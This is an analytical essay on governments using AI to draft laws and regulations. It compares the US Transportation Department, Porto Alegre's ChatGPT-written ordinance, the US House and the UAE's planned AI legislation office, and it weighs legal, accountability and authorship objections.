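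A staff member briefed on the work said the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule. The rule was still unpublished in January, so outsiders could not judge it. The department, Zerzan and the attorney who had announced the demonstration did not respond to ProPublica's requests for comment. Zerzan had called the department the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this, and one dismissed it as marketing.

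### The legal test for agency rules

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, consider the public's comments, and explain the final version. A court can strike the rule down as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if the explanation is inadequate. Judges assess the reasons the agency gave when it acted, so its lawyers can't defend the rule with new reasons later.

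The Transportation Department has lost on this point before. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the repeal of a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The department had concluded that the automatic belts would do little good, but it had not explained why it didn't just require airbags. Under that decision, an agency has to justify removing a rule as well as making one, and this requirement would apply to DOGE's proposal.

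Agencies explain their reasons for a rule in the preamble, the long text that comes before the rule itself. One staff member recalled that the presenter at the December demonstration called most of what goes into the department's preambles "word salad" and thought Gemini was well suited to writing it. Courts read the preamble to judge whether the agency thought the matter through, so although some of it may be padding, a careless sentence there can lead a court to overturn the rule.

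AI drafting doesn't automatically fail this test, which concerns the reasoning and the evidence rather than who wrote the first draft. Officials have always signed explanations that junior staff wrote. The danger is that officials pick a result and the model supplies reasons that nobody at the agency weighed. Ascher quotes Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law at Ohio State University: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." He also points out that language models will produce weak but presentable arguments on request.

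Ascher, a lawyer at Governing for Impact, criticises the administration's staff cuts but expects agencies under any party to use AI for rulemaking. He would let them use it to do research, raise objections to their own proposals, and draft prose that staff then check. But he thinks an agency should not give AI a task if checking the answer takes as much work as doing the task. For example, a lawyer can check whether a rule fits one court decision that the model cites, but checking a claim that the rule fits every relevant decision means doing the research again.

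AI's work is hardest to check when it reviews public comments. A proposal can attract thousands of them, and the agency must answer the significant ones or risk having a court strike down the rule. AI can sort and summarise the comments quickly, but the only sure way to know whether it missed an important objection is to read them all. Ascher suggests testing the AI on comments from past rulemakings and comparing its results with the agency's own analysis. That would at least give the agency an error rate before it relied on the tool.

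He leaves open whether AI drafting is compatible with the legal doctrines, but he argues more firmly that an agency should have AI produce only as many drafts as its staff can properly review. The Transportation Department's plan would increase the number of drafts after the department lost many of the lawyers who could review them.

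## What changes when AI drafting belongs to a permanent state body?

A permanent body can limit its AI drafts to the number its lawyers have time to review. Lawyers for the US House or Porto Alegre's council cannot, because they must deal with whatever text the members send. The UAE office also plans to give its model far more information than a councillor's prompt contains, and to keep using the model after a law takes effect.

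In the UAE column below, "observed" means something has happened, and "design" means the government has announced it but has not yet shown it in use.

| | UAE office | Porto Alegre | US House | US Transportation Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the use | The Cabinet, in April 2025 (observed) | One councillor, for himself | Individual staffers and outside groups | The department's leaders |
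| What data the model sees | Federal and local laws, court rulings, procedures and public services (design) | A 49-word prompt, plus its training data | Whatever the user supplies, plus its training data | Unclear; staff have the department's own version of Gemini |
| Which stages it touches | Finding gaps, drafting, forecasting effects, monitoring (design) | The bill and its statement of reasons | Mostly first drafts | The proposed rule and its preamble |
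| Whether users disclose it | Transparency is a stated principle, but the releases mention no labels on AI-drafted laws (design) | Six days after the law took effect | Seldom | Unclear |
| Who checks the text | Specialists, then the Cabinet and the other constitutional bodies (design) | Council staff and a committee, unaware of ChatGPT | The Office of the Legislative Counsel | Staff, the White House, public commenters and, if someone sues, judges |
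| Who answers for errors | The people who approve and issue the law (design) | Rosário and the council | The member who introduces the bill | The department |

People remain responsible in all four cases. An article in Tech Policy Press stresses that an agency is responsible for its rules no matter what software wrote them, and the UAE's General Secretariat said in May 2025 that human legislators would approve and issue regulations. Someone harmed by an American rule can ask a court to examine the agency's reasons, but the UAE government's releases don't indicate whether courts or citizens could find out what the AI contributed to a law.

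### An illustration: the stolen water meter

Suppose lawmakers want to spare residents the cost of stolen water meters, but an existing provision makes whoever has custody of a meter pay for its loss. This example is hypothetical, and only the Porto Alegre route resembles something that happened.

In Porto Alegre, the council's drafting section moved the rule ChatGPT had drafted into the 1987 law on water services, so its lawyers would probably have noticed a conflict with another article of that law. They could more easily have missed a conflict with a different law or with the water department's standard contract.

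A bill in the US House might bar utilities that receive federal grants from charging customers for stolen meters. The Comparative Print Suite would be little help, because a free-standing bill like this changes no existing wording. A lawyer would have to find the conflicting custody provision some other way. If that provision were in a city ordinance, the conflict might go unnoticed until a utility complained.

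Suppose an agency that regulates water meters drafted rules the way the Transportation Department does. If its staff missed the clash, water companies would have a strong reason to point it out in their public comments, because the rule would cost them money. They would catch it late, but they are a better source on the rules they work under than any official or model. The agency could still miss the objection if it relied on AI to sort the comments.

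The UAE system would have the best chance of catching the clash early. Its database is meant to link the custody provision to court rulings on it, so the system could flag the clash before drafting began. It would miss the clash if a local utility's rules never reached the database, or if the model failed to identify "custody" and "theft" as relevant to the same question. The system could still find the problem later through disputes in court.

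Neither ChatGPT's 30-day deadline nor its waiver of water bills contradicted existing law, so even a perfect search for conflicts would not have flagged them. A reviewer can catch these provisions only by asking who wanted them.

### The claim to be first

*UAE turns to AI to draft the laws of the future* (Dillon, 2025) wrongly made the broad claim that the UAE was poised to become the first country to use AI to assist in lawmaking. Porto Alegre had enacted an ordinance written by ChatGPT in 2023, and the French tax administration had already built a model to summarise amendments.

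In *AI-Generated Law* (2025), published on Schneier on Security a month after the UAE's announcement, security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders rejected the claim. They pointed out that even a comprehensive AI review of existing law would not be new, since Ohio began using AI to revise its administrative code in 2020. Jon Husted, then the state's lieutenant governor, claims the work removed 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation. That figure suggests a large project, but it doesn't show whether the deleted rules had any effect.

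The consulting firm Deloitte describes several more such projects. Virginia has a pilot in which AI agents scan statutes, regulations and guidance for contradictions and redundancies. New South Wales has a "Legislation Twin" that puts its laws into one machine-readable system, much like the core of the UAE's planned digital twin. Deloitte sells services to governments and has reason to describe such projects favourably, but these examples greatly weaken the UAE's claim to be first with either technique.

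UAE officials usually make a narrower claim. In May 2025, the General Secretariat called its project the first "integrated" system for drafting, developing and implementing regulations with AI, according to UAE Legislation. BSA Law similarly contrasts the UAE's single federal office, which oversees the whole cycle, with the limited pilots run by other countries. Vincent Straub, an Oxford researcher quoted in LCRS Politica's *UAE set to use AI to write laws in world first*, considered the plan to anticipate needed legal changes particularly novel.

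This narrower claim holds, because none of the other projects gives one office responsibility for a law from the first idea to the review of its effects. But so far the UAE is first only in setting up such an office, since the system will not open to users before 2027.

### What a permanent office adds

Porto Alegre offers some evidence that permanent reviewers are useful. The council's staff did not know that a chatbot had written the bill, but they caught the unfinished statement of reasons and moved the rule to a better place. Reviewers who knew that a chatbot had written a bill could also look for provisions that nobody had requested.

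A legislature can employ good lawyers without its own AI, however, so the stronger arguments for a state system concern data and records. A government can connect court rulings and administrative procedures that a councillor with a chatbot would struggle to collect. It can also log each draft and the names of the officials who accepted or changed it. BSA Law expects this record to make the process easier to audit. If one provision failed, the office could look up other laws for which the model had made a similar suggestion.

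A log would show that a 30-day deadline came from the model and that a particular official agreed to it. Porto Alegre's councillors voted without that information. People affected by the law would also know which office to complain to. The log would not, however, explain where the model got the deadline.

Straub also mentions possible savings, since governments often pay law firms to review legislation. Speed is a weaker argument for AI drafting because, according to Schneier and Sanders, drafting is rarely what holds up a law. People take much longer to bargain over its content, even within a small ruling elite.

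### Objections and replies

One model can repeat the same mistake in many laws. If 100 drafters write one law each, and each has a 5% chance of misreading the legal meaning of "employer", about five laws will be wrong. If one model writes all 100, and there is a 5% chance that it learned the wrong meaning, the average is still five, but there is a 5% chance that every law is wrong. Flawed data could spread bias in the same way, a risk that the AI news site The Decoder raised when the UAE announced its plan.

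A shared mistake is at least easier to repair once someone finds it, because the office can search for the term and amend all the laws together. The UAE also promises to evaluate and pilot each new use of AI. But the office might use the same model to check the drafts, which would be risky because a model that misreads "employer" when writing will probably misread it when checking. A separate model or an ordinary citation search would be a better check. Straub said in 2025 that AI models still invented things and could not be trusted. Models have improved since then, so mistakes are less likely, but one mistake can still affect just as many laws.

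Reviewers may also start approving drafts out of habit. Someone who has read 49 sound drafts will probably read the fiftieth less carefully. Two law professors raised related worries with NPR. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington fears that lawmakers who depend on AI may never learn to write laws. Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania thinks they might stop working through the problems themselves.

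According to the UAE Cabinet, Maryam Al Hammadi, who heads the General Secretariat, wants to train legislators and lawyers to work with AI and prepare them for new jobs that combine law with data skills. Training helps people recognise errors, but it doesn't keep them alert. The office could test alertness by planting known errors in some drafts and publishing the share that reviewers caught. Careless approval also happens outside permanent offices, as it did with Rosário's first bill.

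The most serious objection, made by Schneier and Sanders, is that AI would help the UAE's ruling families write and impose the policies they already want while making those policies look objective. They note that the country has no direct elections of legislators and that Freedom House rates its political rights poorly.

AI drafting could make the rulers' existing power easier to use, though it gives them no new legal power, because the Cabinet already drafts federal bills and the Federal National Council already lacks a veto. Detailed legislation now takes many officials, some of whom may object to what they are writing or at least ask awkward questions. If the government needed fewer officials to draft laws, it would hear fewer objections.

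Schneier and Sanders also expect AI to make laws more complex, with separate provisions for dozens or even thousands of special cases. This would help a government or lobbyist hide what the political scientist Amy McKay calls "microlegislation", small loopholes that readers miss until they take effect. A reader commenting on the essay as Felix objected that if an AI faithfully applied a general principle to every case, it would add nothing to a law that stated the principle. This is a fair point about honest drafting, but people who write loopholes usually don't want to state the principle behind them.

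Al Hammadi responds that faster lawmaking must strengthen constitutional safeguards and that humans must remain responsible. This addresses the fear that a machine will take over, but Schneier and Sanders worry about the humans in charge of it. Outside oversight would address their concern better. BSA Law has called for independent audits, but the federal AI authority created in June 2026 reports directly to the Cabinet, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). An audit by that authority would not be independent of the Cabinet's own drafting office.

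Public access would help as well. Schneier and Sanders see the most promise in the UAE's proposed interactive platforms, where residents could comment on legislation. Residents could also use AI to search drafts for loopholes. Al Hammadi has named government bodies, legislators and legal specialists as the users for 2027, so residents, who have the most reason to look for loopholes, would have to wait.

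Contractors are another source of influence. Presight and PwC helped to write the white paper, and in the government's announcement, published by UAE Legislation, a PwC partner says the firm is applying its legal and AI services "at national scale". Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family, heads G42, Presight's majority owner, so the rulers have interests on both sides of the contract. PwC also advises businesses, which would benefit from early knowledge of new rules.

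The General Secretariat replies that it oversees the system's development and that the data will be secure and comply with data protection law. Dependence on a company is hard to avoid. Rosário used OpenAI's model, and the Transportation Department plans to use Google's. But OpenAI had no role in designing Porto Alegre's legislative procedure. A government in the UAE's position needs to be able to replace its contractors and should keep a record of every change they make to the model.

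Finally, an office with a mandate to propose amendments will tend to propose them. Marie Chowdhry of Pinsent Masons expects businesses in the UAE to face faster changes in regulation and closer monitoring. According to the white paper, however, coherence comes before speed. How often the office amends the same law will show whether it keeps to that priority.

### Law without an author

Many legal philosophers think that lawmakers can create law only if they intend to. ChatGPT has no intentions, so on this view the text it wrote for Porto Alegre's ordinance could not be law, yet the ordinance is in force. Rabanos and Spaić discuss this problem in *The Death of the Legal Author*.

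They first ask whether the user's intention can count as the AI's. When a drafter uses AI only for research, the drafter is still the author. Someone who types a prompt and accepts the result, as Rosário did, intends to make a law but has not intended its particular content. If an AI someday wrote laws without a prompt, there would be no human intention to attribute to it.

Rabanos and Spaić prefer to drop the requirement altogether. They argue that a text becomes law because a legal system's procedures produce it and people use it as law. Judges then decide what it means, as they do with human-written statutes. In their thought experiment, a tribe finds a book of rules, adopts it at a meeting and lives by it. A member later discovers that cats produced the text by stepping on typewriters and that a person picked out the sensible passages. He announces that the tribe has no law, but Rabanos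 and Spaić think he is wrong because the book still does everything that law does.

The argument is convincing about authors, but the tribe did decide to adopt the book, so somebody's intention still matters, even if it isn't the writer's. Francesca Poggi, a philosopher whose work the paper discusses, accepts that legislators intend to approve a text, though they may share no intention about its meaning.

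A bill written by a chatbot can therefore be valid law, as Porto Alegre's is. But a judge who has to decide what counts as an owner's "negligence" will look for the purpose of the exception. The model had no purpose in writing it, and it also wrote the statement of reasons. Officials in a state drafting office could help judges more by recording why they accepted each provision, but the record would mislead judges if the AI wrote those reasons too.

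Legislators often don't write their own bills. Staff draft many of them, and lobbyists supply text that members adopt with few changes, as NPR's experts pointed out. "The sponsor didn't write it" is therefore a weak objection to a chatbot's bill. But a staffer can explain a clause, and a lobbyist has a client whose interests opponents can investigate. The closest comparison for a state office is with government lawyers, and it holds only while the office employs people who understand the drafts well enough to explain them.

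The text of Barry Finegold's Massachusetts bill attributed any errors to its human authors and not to the language model. A state office could adopt the same rule if it named its own human authors.

### California's proposed limit

Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, plans to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would forbid AI to replace human decision-making in lawmaking. Legislators could still use AI to research, compare and summarise laws, and the amendment would not ban AI drafting outright. Two-thirds of each chamber would have to approve it before it went to the voters. A law would be invalid if AI had replaced human judgement in making it. Krell did not explain to NPR who would decide whether this had happened, or how.

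Calo objects that such a ban must specify which uses it forbids and to whom, and the Porto Alegre ordinance shows why. ChatGPT generated the 30-day deadline, Rosário kept it, and the council voted for it unanimously. If the vote counts as a human decision, the amendment would never invalidate anything, because every law needs a vote. Otherwise, a court would have to judge how much thought the members gave to the text, and many bills written by lobbyists would do poorly by that standard.

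Proof would be difficult too. At its error rate, the English detector built by Suvanto and colleagues would wrongly flag about three paragraphs in a 50-paragraph bill written entirely by people. A detector also can only suggest who chose the words, not show who made the decisions.

An office like the UAE's would be easier to judge, because its logs would record which text came from the AI and what officials did with it. But this also creates an incentive to hide the use of AI, since opponents could use an office's honest records in a lawsuit, whereas a legislator who hid a chatbot's work would leave little evidence. The UAE's rule on human sign-off is as vague as Krell's proposal, because the government hasn't specified in its releases which decisions the rule covers. A more precise rule would list the decisions that a person must make, such as who pays and who is exempt, and require a record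 of who made them.
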